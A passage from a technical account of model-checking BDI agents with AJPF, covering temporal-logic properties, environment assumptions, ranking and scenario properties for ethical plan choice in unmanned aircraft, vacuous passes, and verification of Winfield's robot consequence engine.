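| B(ag, f) | f follows from agent ag's beliefs, by the rules of its language | B(lifter, human(3,4)) |
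| G(ag, f) | f is one of the agent's goals | G(medic, assist_human(5,5)) |
| I(ag, f) | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | I(lifter, goto55then34) |
| ItD(ag, f) | the agent intends to take action f | ItD(lifter, move_to(5,5)) |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, by this agent | A(lifter, move_to(5,5)) |
| P(f) | f is a percept that currently holds in the environment | P(human(5,5)) |

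The 2011 version has all of these except ItD. The goal and intention operators distinguish between wanting something and doing something about it. For example, if an agent has the goal of freeing a survivor but has not found a plan for it, G is true and I is false.

Formulas can join these statements with "and", "or" and "not", and with two temporal operators. The formula φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ becomes true at some point and that φ holds at every moment before then. The formula φ R ψ, read "φ releases ψ", means that ψ must hold up to and including the moment when φ becomes true, or for ever if φ never does. "Eventually" and "always" are special cases:

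◇φ = true U φ

□φ = false R φ

The 2011 paper and the 2024 manual both swap the two operands of R in its definition. Under that definition, "false R φ" could never be true, but the tool's output in the manual uses it in the standard way, to mean "always φ". The mistake therefore seems to be only in the text.

The language is deliberately simple. An operator such as B applies to a single basic statement, so a property cannot refer to what one agent believes about another's beliefs. The language also has no variables that range over objects, so to say that a robot visits every square of a three-by-three grid, the user has to write nine conditions and join them with "and". AJPF cannot express deadlines or probabilities, but *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) describes exporting its models to model checkers that can.

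A property can refer only to facts that the program or its environment records. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) wanted to check whether a simulated robot rescued people whenever it could. The simulation did not record when a person was in danger or when the robot had a safe path to that person, so the researchers added percepts for both. These percepts were used only in properties and did not affect the robot's behaviour.

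### Looking for a violation during the search

The requirement for the robot with two percepts can now be written as

□(B(robot, obstacle) → ◇A(robot, stop))

which means that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops. As in any model checking, AJPF looks for a run that satisfies the negation:

◇(B(robot, obstacle) ∧ □¬A(robot, stop))

On such a run, the agent at some point believes there is an obstacle, and its last action is never "stop" from then on.

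AJPF turns this negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite diagram of states and arrows that accepts or rejects infinite runs. This one needs only two states, "waiting" and "violating". The automaton can stay in "waiting" whatever happens. It can move to "violating" if the agent believes there is an obstacle and its last action wasn't stopping. It can stay there only as long as the robot doesn't stop. The automaton accepts a run if it can stay in "violating" for ever.

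AJPF explores the program and the automaton together, rather than first working out every state of the program and then comparing the result with the automaton. Fisher and Dennis point out that the combination may have a huge number of states. Each step of the search reaches a pair of states, one from the program and one from the automaton. If the automaton has several possible moves, as it does when the robot first detects an obstacle, AJPF tries each of them, so a complicated property also adds branches to the search.

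Suppose the programmer has given the follow plan priority. The environment supplies both percepts, the automaton moves to "violating", and the robot follows the path. The environment supplies both percepts again, and the robot follows the path again. The program and the automaton are now in the same states as one step earlier. The robot could repeat this loop forever without stopping, so AJPF has found a violation. If the stop plan has priority, the robot stops as soon as it has both percepts, and the automaton cannot stay in "violating". Every other attempt ends the same way, so the property holds.

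The faulty robot fails only because the environment can keep supplying both percepts forever. On a run where the `path` percept soon disappears, the robot drives towards the obstacle for a while and then stops, which satisfies "eventually". A property with "eventually" allows any finite delay, so a designer who wants the robot to stop at once needs a stricter formula.

When a check fails, AJPF prints the pairs along the offending run. The manual's example uses the agents with the block and the flag, and checks that the second agent eventually believes it is holding the block. The log shows a counterexample that passes through program states 0 to 6. The second agent puts down its flag, performs its random action and goes to sleep. The first agent puts down the block only after that. The second agent wakes up, but goes back to sleep without taking the block. It would have picked up the block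 if the first agent had put it down before the flag was down, so whether the property holds depends on who acts first. The programmer can save the sequence of choices that led to the failure and replay it in the ordinary interpreter, without the model checker.

The result also depends on how often AJPF compares the program with the automaton, which by default is after every reasoning cycle. Users can restrict the comparison to points where the search might branch, which leaves fewer states to store, but Dennis warns that this can skip important states. For example, an agent might form the intention to take a forbidden action and carry it out between two comparisons, and a check of a property about intended actions would then miss it.

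### Checking the agent apart from the vehicle

In the robot example, two yes-or-no percepts replace the real surroundings, the camera and the software that interprets its images. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018; also published in a journal in 2016) describes a general method for making this replacement. The method starts by changing the traditional safety requirement, □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens), to □B ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening), which concerns only the agent's beliefs.

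They explain this formula as meaning that the agent never believes something bad is happening, but it literally means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, which is a stronger condition. An agent with no information either way satisfies only the weaker version. AJPF can directly express only that version, □¬B(agent, bad), because its belief operator applies to basic statements without "not". Designers can partly close the gap by requiring a positive belief before an action, for example that an aircraft takes off only if the agent believes the runway is clear.

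The next task is to list everything that could reach the agent from outside. For the robot that searches for earthquake survivors, the list has one item, whether it sees a human in its current square. The list for the satellites in the same study is longer. A separate program turns their sensor readings into beliefs such as `broken(x)` (thruster x is broken), and the team read its code to find every belief it could produce. Another component made up a new name for each manoeuvre it calculated, so the possible names seemed unlimited. But the agent passes these names on without examining them, so a single made-up name could represent them all.

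A verification environment then takes the place of the rest of the satellite. It has to be written in Java because JPF runs only Java programs. Each time the agent acts, the environment randomly selects which of the listed inputs to supply. An ordinary run would produce one random sequence, but JPF branches at every random selection and explores all the possibilities. The environment therefore doesn't need to model orbits or fuel. If the agent orders a thruster repair, the environment reports in one branch that the thruster works again and in another that it is still broken. For an agent like Ethan, the planner is also outside the agent, so a full check would have to vary the plans it proposes and the principles those plans risk violating.

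With the surroundings removed, some natural requirements are no longer provable. One of the rescue robots lifts rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that it will ever believe the survivor is free, because on some branches the sensors never give that report. Dennis and colleagues instead verified that if the robot believes there is a human at a certain position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free:

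B(lifter, human(X,Y)) → ◇(I(lifter, free(human)) ∨ B(lifter, free(human)))

Model checking found faults that earlier tests of the satellite software had missed. Those tests had used physical test vehicles and a simulation in which a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures. The agent lacked plans for some cases in which its information changed quickly. In one, it had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received a report that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster it had repaired broke again. The team added plans for these cases.

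### How much to assume about the world

An environment that can supply any combination of inputs at any step is unconstrained. Dennis's keynote paper calls it unstructured. If the list of inputs is complete, every sequence that the real world could produce is among those that the check explores:

runs(real world) ⊆ runs(unconstrained environment)

Any property that holds on all the runs on the right also holds on all the runs on the left. A pass in an unconstrained environment is therefore a strong result, and obtaining it doesn't require predicting how the world behaves.

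Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so even in this environment the inputs change only when the agent acts. If a real aircraft receives a warning while its agent is still deciding, the check may not have covered that sequence. The simplification seems reasonable for an agent that decides in milliseconds, but harder to defend for one that waits several seconds for a planner.

Failed checks are less informative than successful ones, because the runs checked include many that could never happen. In an unconstrained environment, a car can be at its speed limit at one step and far below it at the next. A counterexample that depends on such a jump is spurious, but someone has to examine it to find out. Properties that require the agent to succeed are especially likely to fail. For example, a satellite cannot be guaranteed to reach its position if the report that it has arrived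 may never come.

One remedy is to write the assumptions into the property. Dennis and colleagues did this for a satellite that had to take up the middle position in a line. They assumed that whenever the agent requests a plan for getting there it eventually receives one, and that whenever it executes the plan it eventually believes it has arrived. The property they checked has the form

(planning succeeds ∧ execution succeeds) → ◇B(satellite, maintaining(middle))

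Readers can see from the formula which assumptions the result depends on. Engineers can then try to establish those assumptions separately, for instance by analysing the control system.

In the survivor search, model checking established that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the survivor stays in one place. With these assumptions added, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot really finds the survivor. The proof fails if the survivor can move, since the survivor might never be in the same square as the robot.

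However, long assumptions produce a large automaton. The team wanted to verify that the satellite would reach its position even if thrusters broke, as long as they could be repaired. Assumptions about all three thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. The team therefore changed what the environment could supply so that only one thruster could break.

This second remedy produces a constrained environment, which reduces the number of branches by leaving out combinations or sequences of inputs that the designers consider impossible. For the satellites, a check with no thruster failures generated 33 states, while one that let all three thrusters break generated 16,609, although the two checks tested slightly different properties. A pass now holds only if the designers' assumptions do, and these may be hidden in the environment's code, where a regulator is unlikely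 to look. Dennis and colleagues therefore published the permitted inputs next to each result.

A wrong assumption can hide the fault that the check should find. Suppose the designers of the robot with two percepts assume that it never detects an obstacle and a path at the same time, perhaps because they expect an obstacle to hide the path. This assumption removes the fourth branch, so the program with the wrong priority passes.

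*Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives a similar example, a cruise control with four percepts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at its speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. An unconstrained environment supplies all 16 combinations. Excluding those in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once leaves 12. Dennis describes a constrained environment that also assumes the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The property checked was that once the car has believed that accelerating is safe, it will always eventually believe either that accelerating is safe or that it is braking. The check needed 4,906 states in the unconstrained environment and 1,677 in the constrained one, where it took about a quarter of the time.

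The original program could overrule a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The researchers removed this safeguard and repeated the check. The altered program failed in the unconstrained environment but passed in the constrained one, where the safeguard is never needed because no driver accelerates unsafely. They then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time. A separate program monitored the assumptions and raised a warning when the driver broke them.

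## Stating the properties an ethical choice must satisfy

The obvious requirement for an agent that makes ethical choices is that it always does the right thing, but nobody can write that as a formula without first settling what the right thing is. That is harder than agreeing that a robot should stop for an obstacle. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper on specifying agent ethics uses the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem as an example. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about what to do, and small changes to the story change their answers. If people can't agree on the correct output for a single input, a general requirement is even harder to state.

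One response is to ask the people affected by a system for their values, and to have them approve the ranking that the designers derive from those values. Dennis and Fisher consider this insufficient, and give the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire, although its rules had looked sensible to the researchers who wrote them.

Dennis and Fisher propose two classes of property. Checking ranking properties shows whether the agent carries out its ranking correctly, whatever the ranking is. Checking scenario properties shows whether the ranking gives the answer the designers want in situations where they know what that is. Dennis and Fisher compare this with the traditional division between verification, which establishes whether a team has built its system correctly, and validation, which establishes whether the team has built the correct system.

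### Choosing the least bad plan

The head-on intruder from 2013 provides a worked example of ranking properties. Once the lawful right turn has failed, the agent has to choose among the planner's suggestions. Four principles are at stake, two of them with the same rank:

- φ₁: do not violate the rule to turn right (rank 2)
- φ₂: do not violate the rule to stay above 500 feet (rank 2)
- φ₃: do not collide with objects on the ground (rank 3)
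- φ₄: do not collide with aircraft (rank 4)

The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | Principles at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | φ₁ | 2 |
| Emergency landing | φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | 2, 3, 4 |
| Return to base | φ₄ | 4 |

Under the plan order, the agent should turn left first, return to base if that fails, and attempt the emergency landing only as a last resort. The return and the landing both risk a collision with an aircraft, but the landing also risks two other violations.

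Dennis and colleagues checked one formula for each principle:

```
□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))
```

The belief `concern(φ₁)` means that the agent's chosen plan risks violating φ₁. The belief `others_violate` holds for a list of principles if every untried plan risks violating at least one of them. The last formula therefore means that the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every untried plan risks that too. If all the formulas hold, the gravest violation risked by the chosen plan is never worse than the gravest risked by an untried one.

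AJPF's property language had no operators for plans or ethical principles, so the team turned this information into beliefs. As the agent ran, the Ethan interpreter recorded which plans applied, which of them the agent had already tried, which principles each plan put at risk and which principles the chosen plan put at risk. The team also gave the agent rules for deriving `others_violate` from these records. With shorter names, the main rules are:

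```
untried(P)          if  applicable(P) and not already_tried(P)
clear_plan(L)       if  untried(P) and P violates nothing in L
others_violate(L)   if  not clear_plan(L)
```

In these rules, "not" means that the agent cannot derive the statement, so `others_violate` holds whenever the agent cannot find an untried plan that avoids every violation on the list.

In the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the model checker explored every way the plans could succeed or fail. On the run where they all fail, the agent first turns left, which makes `concern(φ₁)` true. Both untried plans risk violating φ₄, which is on the list for φ₁, so the first formula holds. The agent then returns to base, and the last formula holds because the only untried plan, the landing, also risks violating φ₄. When the agent attempts the landing, it has no untried plans left, so all four formulas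 hold.

AJPF verified each formula in 21 to 25 seconds and explored 54 states on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that verifying four properties in the 2016 version of the study took four days.

The longer time may reflect a wider search. Dennis listed three ways the group had varied the aircraft's situation, first in the 2021 talk on explicitly ethical agents and again in *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023). One is to fix the plans and vary whether they succeed, as in the intruder case. Another is to vary which plans are available. The most thorough is to use anonymous plans, which consist only of their labels, and go through every combination of violated principles. With four principles, a plan can have 2⁴ = 16 labels,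 so three plans have 16³ = 4,096 combinations. In the intruder case, the agent makes only two real comparisons, one among all three plans and one between the two that remain after the left turn fails.

### A wrong choice that passes

Suppose a programming error makes the agent choose the emergency landing as soon as the left turn has failed, without first trying to return to base. This is the wrong choice under the plan order, but all four formulas still hold. The landing makes `concern(φ₂)`, `concern(φ₃)` and `concern(φ₄)` true. The only untried plan is the return to base, which risks violating φ₄, and φ₄ is on all the lists. The formula for φ₁ therefore holds whether or not the agent still has the belief `concern(φ₁)` from the left turn.

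The formulas miss this error because they compare only the gravest violation in each plan, which is just the first step of the plan order. The landing and the return to base are equal at rank 4 and differ only at lower ranks. One more formula, built from the same beliefs, would catch the error:

```
□((B concern(φ₃) ∧ B concern(φ₄)) → B others_violate([φ₃]))
```

Under this property, if the chosen plan risks hitting both an aircraft and something on the ground, every untried plan must also risk hitting something on the ground. The faulty agent violates the property because it has not tried returning to base, which does not put φ₃ at risk. The correct agent satisfies it because it has already tried returning to base by the time it chooses the landing.

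The same gap would matter in the low-fuel emergency. The road and the field with power lines have the same gravest violation, so formulas like the original four would allow the agent to land beside the power lines even when the road was available. They would still rule out the field with people, where the gravest violation has a higher rank. In the failed-brakes case, each of the three plans has a different gravest violation, so the formulas would be enough.

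Dennis and colleagues wrote that "further similar properties", beyond their four formulas, could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they did not print any. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher described the Ethan checks as showing that the agent violates a principle only when "all the other available options were worse". The four formulas from 2013 do not establish this, because they allow the agent to choose the worse of two plans when the most serious violation in each is equally bad.

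How many formulas would cover the whole plan order? One for each combination of principles that a chosen plan could violate is enough, which makes 15 for four principles. Each formula requires every untried plan to be at least as bad as that combination. For example, if the chosen plan breaks both the right-turn rule and the 500-foot rule, then every untried plan must break both as well, or risk one of the graver violations. Two lists express this:

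```
□((B concern(φ₁) ∧ B concern(φ₂)) →
     (B others_violate([φ₁, φ₃, φ₄]) ∧ B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])))
```

Ten principles would need up to 1,023 such formulas. A program could generate them from the policy, or the designers could replace them with a single formula that uses a belief rule to compare two plans directly. But that rule would duplicate the comparison under test, and a programmer who had misunderstood the plan order might make the same mistake in both.

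A formula can also be too strict. Although φ₁ and φ₂ have the same rank, the list in the formula for φ₂ leaves out φ₁. If one plan broke only the 500-foot rule and another broke only the right-turn rule, the agent could properly choose either, but the formula for φ₂ would fail if the agent chose the first. No such pair of plans occurs in the intruder case, so the 2013 result is unaffected, but the formula would produce false alarms in a search over anonymous plans.

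### Checking the answer in chosen scenarios

Scenario properties make no reference to ranks. In their 2024 account, Dennis and Fisher illustrate them with an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. There are four possible sites, and each plan's label uses the general principles instead of concrete ones:

- an empty field, which violates nothing
- an empty public road, which risks damage to property
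- a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property
- a field with people in it, which risks harm to people

The team model checked the agent's behaviour for every combination of available sites. One requirement was that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is not available. In AJPF's operators, this could be written as

□(ItD(aircraft, land(road)) → ¬B(aircraft, available(empty_field)))

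which means that whenever the agent intends to land on the road, it does not believe that the empty field is available. Four sites give 16 combinations, and it is easy to work out what the policy permits in each:

| Available sites | Combinations | Choice the policy permits |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | The empty field |
| The road, the power-line field or both, but not the empty field | 6 | The road or the power-line field |
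| Only the field with people | 1 | The field with people |
| None | 1 | No landing plan |

In the second row, the road and the field with power lines have the same label, so the policy does not determine which one the agent should prefer. Under the more detailed labels of 2013, the road was better. A designer who wanted the aircraft to prefer the road could add that preference as a scenario property. If the check then failed, the agent might still be comparing the options correctly, in which case the remedy would be a more detailed policy.

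People who don't know the ranking can judge a scenario property, since it describes what the aircraft does. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating temporal-logic properties into natural language, so that stakeholders without a formal background can check that they match the requirements. That seems easier for "the aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available" than for a statement about lists of principles and untried plans. With a scenario property, stakeholders say what should happen and the model checker works out whether the rules produce that outcome, so stakeholders don't have to predict the effects of the rules themselves.

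The method depends on scenarios with a widely accepted answer, such as preferring an empty field to a public road. A scenario property for the trolley problem would only reflect the opinion of whoever wrote it. Dennis and Fisher do not claim to have solved such dilemmas, and call for a more systematic search for the properties that ethical systems should have. They also suggest that, after deployment, a system that learned its users' values and stored them as explicit rules could recheck those rules against standard scenarios and raise a warning if the users' preferences seemed contrary to standard ethics.

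An agent can pass the landing check without following the plan order. For example, it might mistakenly add up the ranks of the violations and pick the plan with the lowest sum. In the 2024 scenario, no site violates more than one principle, so adding up ranks gives the same results as the plan order in all 16 combinations. But with the 2013 labels, the agent could land among the people. Checking a ranking property over all combinations of labels would expose the mistake.

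In the 2021 and 2023 talks, Dennis listed another kind of property, sanity checks, which cover overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. For the aircraft, a sanity check might require that it never turns left to avoid an oncoming aircraft until it has tried turning right. Like a scenario property, this check describes behaviour without referring to the ranking, but it applies in every situation, including those nobody has thought to describe.

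### A policy with its ranks reversed

Ranking properties have the opposite weakness, since an agent can carry out a bad ranking flawlessly. The failed-brakes listing from 2013, with its reversed ranks, shows this by accident:

| Plan | Principles at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
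| Go straight on | manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

An agent that used the listed ranks and drove at the manned aircraft would be obeying its policy, because under that policy turning either way risks a rank 4 violation, while going straight on risks only a rank 1 violation.

The reversal is probably a slip, since Dennis and colleagues number the principles correctly in their listing for the intruder case. But *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes a similar danger in a robot whose priorities depended on hand-written numerical values, where even a syntactically correct typo could completely reverse the priorities.

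Whether a ranking property would catch the reversal depends on where its lists come from. If the designers wrote the lists by hand from the order in the text, the formula for the manned aircraft would be

□(B concern(manned_aircraft) → B others_violate([manned_aircraft]))

and it would fail, because neither turn puts the manned aircraft at risk. If a tool generated the lists from the program's own policy, every principle would be on the list for the manned aircraft, since that principle now has the lowest rank. The formula would then pass. Generating the formulas from the policy saves work and avoids copying errors, but it also removes the only independent statement of what the designers meant.

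A scenario property would expose the error either way:

□(B(aircraft, brakes_failed) → ¬ItD(aircraft, go_straight))

The property requires that the agent never intend to go straight on when it believes its brakes have failed. This is reasonable here because the planner always offers two turns. The agent with the reversed ranks violates the property the first time it makes the choice, and the counterexample shows the three plans and which one the agent selected.

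Other researchers have developed checks on the rules themselves. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) represent ethical decisions in medicine as if-then rules that allow for degrees of truth. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a kind of diagram that a computer can analyse, and search it for structural faults, namely missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) likewise aim to ensure that social, legal and ethical rules are correct and well formed. Structural checks could help the designers of a large policy, but they would not find the reversed ranks, because the reversed policy covers the same four principles as the original and contains no contradiction, circle or redundant entry. Only a person's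 judgement about a particular case can reveal that the order is wrong.

Dyoub and Lisi also object that many studies of machine ethics support their claims with only a few example scenarios, which limits their validity. The criticism applies to scenario properties too, because a model checker can cover every combination of four landing sites but not a kind of site that the designers forgot to include.

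### Properties that pass for the wrong reason

Most of these formulas have the form "if X, then Y", and such a formula holds on any run where X never happens. In the standard example, given in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), the property "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement" is true of any system that never produces a request. Researchers say the property passes vacuously on such a system.

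A constrained environment can easily produce a vacuous pass. If the designers of the intruder check had assumed, to save time, that the left turn always works, the agent would never choose to land or return to base, and the formulas for φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄ would pass without testing anything. An agent that preferred landing to returning to base, or chose between them at random, would also pass.

There is a simple test for this. The verifier replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. If the formula still passes, that part made no difference. For the ground-collision formula, replacing everything after the arrow with "false" leaves

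□¬B concern(φ₃)

which means that the agent never chooses a plan that risks hitting something on the ground. In the 2013 environment this should fail, because the agent attempts the landing when both other plans have failed. The failure would be good news, since it would show that the search had reached a case to which the original formula applies. Under the assumption that the left turn always works, the altered formula would pass and reveal the problem.

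*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem of vacuous passes in 2001 and giving an efficient way to detect them. Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes after a check. The verifier can also run this test in AJPF, just by writing the altered formula and checking it as another property.

Spelling mistakes can have the same effect. The belief operator in a property matches beliefs by name, and the principles in the Ethan programs have long names such as `doNotCollideAirportHardware`. If a designer misspelled one in the "if" part of a formula, the agent would never have a matching belief, and the formula would pass for every program.

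The rule for `others_violate` creates a less obvious risk. Because "not" means that the agent cannot derive a statement, `others_violate` is true whenever the agent has no record of an untried plan. That is the right result when the agent has tried everything. But if a fault in the interpreter prevented it from recording which plans apply, `others_violate` would always be true, and all four formulas would pass no matter what the agent chose. An empty list makes it possible to test for this:

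□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([]))

The list is empty, so no plan can violate a principle on it. This formula therefore holds only if no untried plans remain whenever the agent chooses the left turn. Two remain, so the check should fail, and a pass would mean that the records are incomplete.

The landing requirement can also pass vacuously, because an aircraft that never lands satisfies the ban on landing on a road while an empty field is available. Designers therefore need to pair it with a property that requires action, for example that if the agent believes its fuel is low and the empty field is available, it eventually intends to land there.

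Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that verifiers do not regard every vacuous pass found in real applications as a problem, and that some methods of detecting vacuity make users wait a long time for results that don't interest them. If designers have deliberately made an emergency impossible, they may accept vacuous passes for properties about it. But rare emergencies are the reason for checking ethical choices, so it seems worth finding out whether the search ever reached them.

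### Beliefs added only for the check

Dennis and colleagues considered their bookkeeping beliefs undesirable because beliefs and rules that exist only for verification could affect how the program runs. For example, a programmer might later write a plan that warns air traffic control whenever the agent acquires the belief `concern(φ₄)`. If the team then removed the bookkeeping beliefs before the aircraft entered service, the aircraft would no longer send the warning, and its program would behave differently from the one that was verified.

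The simplest precaution is to search the code and confirm that no plan's trigger or guard refers to the extra beliefs, directly or through other rules. The team could also leave these beliefs in the finished program, so that the aircraft runs exactly what AJPF checked, though this would add some unnecessary computation. A cleaner solution would be a property language with operators for plans and principles, which would need no added beliefs. Dennis and colleagues considered that extension outside the scope of their work.

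Even if the bookkeeping never affects the agent's choices, it has another limitation, because the interpreter that selects the plan also records which plans were possible. If the interpreter wrongly treated returning to base as inapplicable, it would neither select that plan nor record it as untried. The agent would attempt the emergency landing, and every formula about untried plans would still hold, including the extra one. To catch this error, a property has to take the available plans from the verification environment, through AJPF's percept operator, instead of from the agent's beliefs.

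## Checking a robot that predicts the outcomes of its actions

The aircraft agent in the Ethan studies relies on a planner to identify which principles each plan might violate. A robot can instead predict the outcomes of its actions itself, by simulating them before it moves. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a small robot they built that does this with a component they call a consequence engine. The engine is a kind of ethical governor. The robot's controller can work without it, but when the engine is running, it influences which action the controller selects.

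### How a consequence engine chooses

Winfield and colleagues explain the design with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading towards a hole. The robot has four possible actions. The engine simulates each one and scores the outcome for both parties, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
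|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before the human reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine chooses an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the robot moves ahead right, into a collision that it would normally avoid. If it considered only its own safety, it would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues point out that this closely matches Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

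The rule as written has a gap. If the human is walking safely past the hole and the robot would hit them only by moving ahead right, the human's scores are 4 for that move and 0 for the other three. Since the human is not equally safe under every action, the robot may take any action that scores 0 for the human, including driving straight into the hole.

### Trials with real robots

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, and another played the human. The "human" drove straight ahead, swerving around obstacles, but could not detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. The robot with the engine could therefore save it by getting in its way.

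The engine ran every half-second on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to follow about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each. Because there were so many actions, the team replaced the hand-written scores with formulas based on distance. One formula favoured positions near the robot's goal, and a stronger one favoured positions near anybody in danger.

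With one "human" in danger, the robot diverted it from the hole in every run. The team then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved both 3 times, only one 16 times and neither 14 times.

The robot often saved neither "human", although there was clearly time to save one. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that the videos show the robot "dithering". It sets off towards one "human", turns towards the other almost immediately, and loses too much time to reach either. The successful rescues depended on chance, because no two runs began in exactly the same way and the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other.

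The dithering probably has to do with the engine's lack of memory. Every half-second it starts again from the current positions, which helps it correct errors in its predictions as the robot gets closer. But nothing commits the robot to a rescue it has already begun, as an intention would in a BDI agent. A rule for choosing between the two "humans" would also have helped, but Winfield and colleagues left it out because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one.

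### Rebuilding the engine for a model checker

Trials can measure how often the robot succeeds but cannot show that the engine always selects the best action available. Dennis and colleagues, now including Winfield, therefore rebuilt the engine in 2014 so that AJPF could check it, and published the results in 2015. The original was a Python program that mixed ethical scoring with ordinary navigation. The new version is a separate component that receives a list of actions and returns the most ethical ones. The robot then takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. The prototype took less than a week to build.

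The new engine works through a precedence list of parties, here humans and then robots. It keeps only the actions with the lowest score for humans, and from those it keeps only the actions with the lowest score for robots. If s_k(a) is the score of action a for the k-th party on the list, and A₀ contains all the available actions, each step computes

A_k = { a ∈ A_{k−1} : s_k(a) ≤ s_k(b) for every b ∈ A_{k−1} }

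In the example with the hole, the step for humans leaves only the move ahead right, with a score of 4, so the step for robots has nothing left to remove. If the human is walking safely past the hole, the step for humans removes the move ahead right, and the step for robots then removes driving straight into the hole, which closes the gap in the original rule.

The order of the parties is strict. The robot will drive into the hole rather than bump into somebody at low speed, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for outcomes that are particularly bad for the robot. Within a party, however, the engine adds up the scores, which can produce the kind of mistake that Ethan's plan order avoids. If one action would bump into three people and another would let one person fall, the totals are 12 and 10, so the engine would choose the fall. The case study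 has only two humans, so this never arises there.

### The robot, two humans and a hole on a grid

A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start along one side. The robot can move in a straight line to any square in one step. At each step, each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

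AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not verify that the humans never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do. In some situations the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall, so the robot would fall in before reaching the human.

The team then tried a weaker requirement, that the robot saves a human whenever it can. This uses the extra percepts that record when a human is in danger and when the robot has a safe path to them. For human 1, the printed formula is

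□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

The brackets are in the wrong place. The first "always" covers only the part before the arrow, so the formula concerns only runs on which the robot believes at every moment that human 1 is in danger and within reach. There are no such runs, because the humans have to move at least once before the robot can tell that they are in danger. The printed formula therefore passes vacuously, even for a robot that ignores everybody. The intended formula is presumably

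□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

which means that once the robot has believed that human 1 is in danger and within reach, it never believes that human 1 has fallen in. The slip may be only in the printing. For human 1 it makes no difference, since a separate analysis found that human 1 never falls in at all. For human 2, the result depends on which version the team checked.

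Dennis and colleagues had not expected the requirement to hold for both humans, because if both were in danger and within reach, the robot would have to abandon one of them. This never happened, because whenever both moved towards the hole at once, the hole was between the robot and human 2. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, which was one of the safely reachable squares nearest its goal. If it had picked at random among equally good squares, the results would have been different. Winfield and colleagues had refused to use an engineering rule to choose whom to save in the physical trials, but on the grid a detail of the navigation code determined this without anybody having intended it.

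### How often human 2 falls in

Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to find out how often the robot fails. They report that human 1 never falls into the hole and that human 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

The figure for human 2 is almost certainly the wrong way round. The verifiable autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), an open notebook of the work, includes PRISM's output. For human 1, the team asked for the probability of eventually falling in, but for human 2 they entered

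```
P=? [G (!brobothuman2hole)]
```

Here `G` means "always" and `!` means "not". According to *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, a query of this form returns the probability that a statement stays true throughout a run. The statement here is that the robot does not believe human 2 is in the hole. So human 2 stays safe with probability 0.71875 and falls with probability 0.28125.

With this correction, the grid results compare with the trials as follows:

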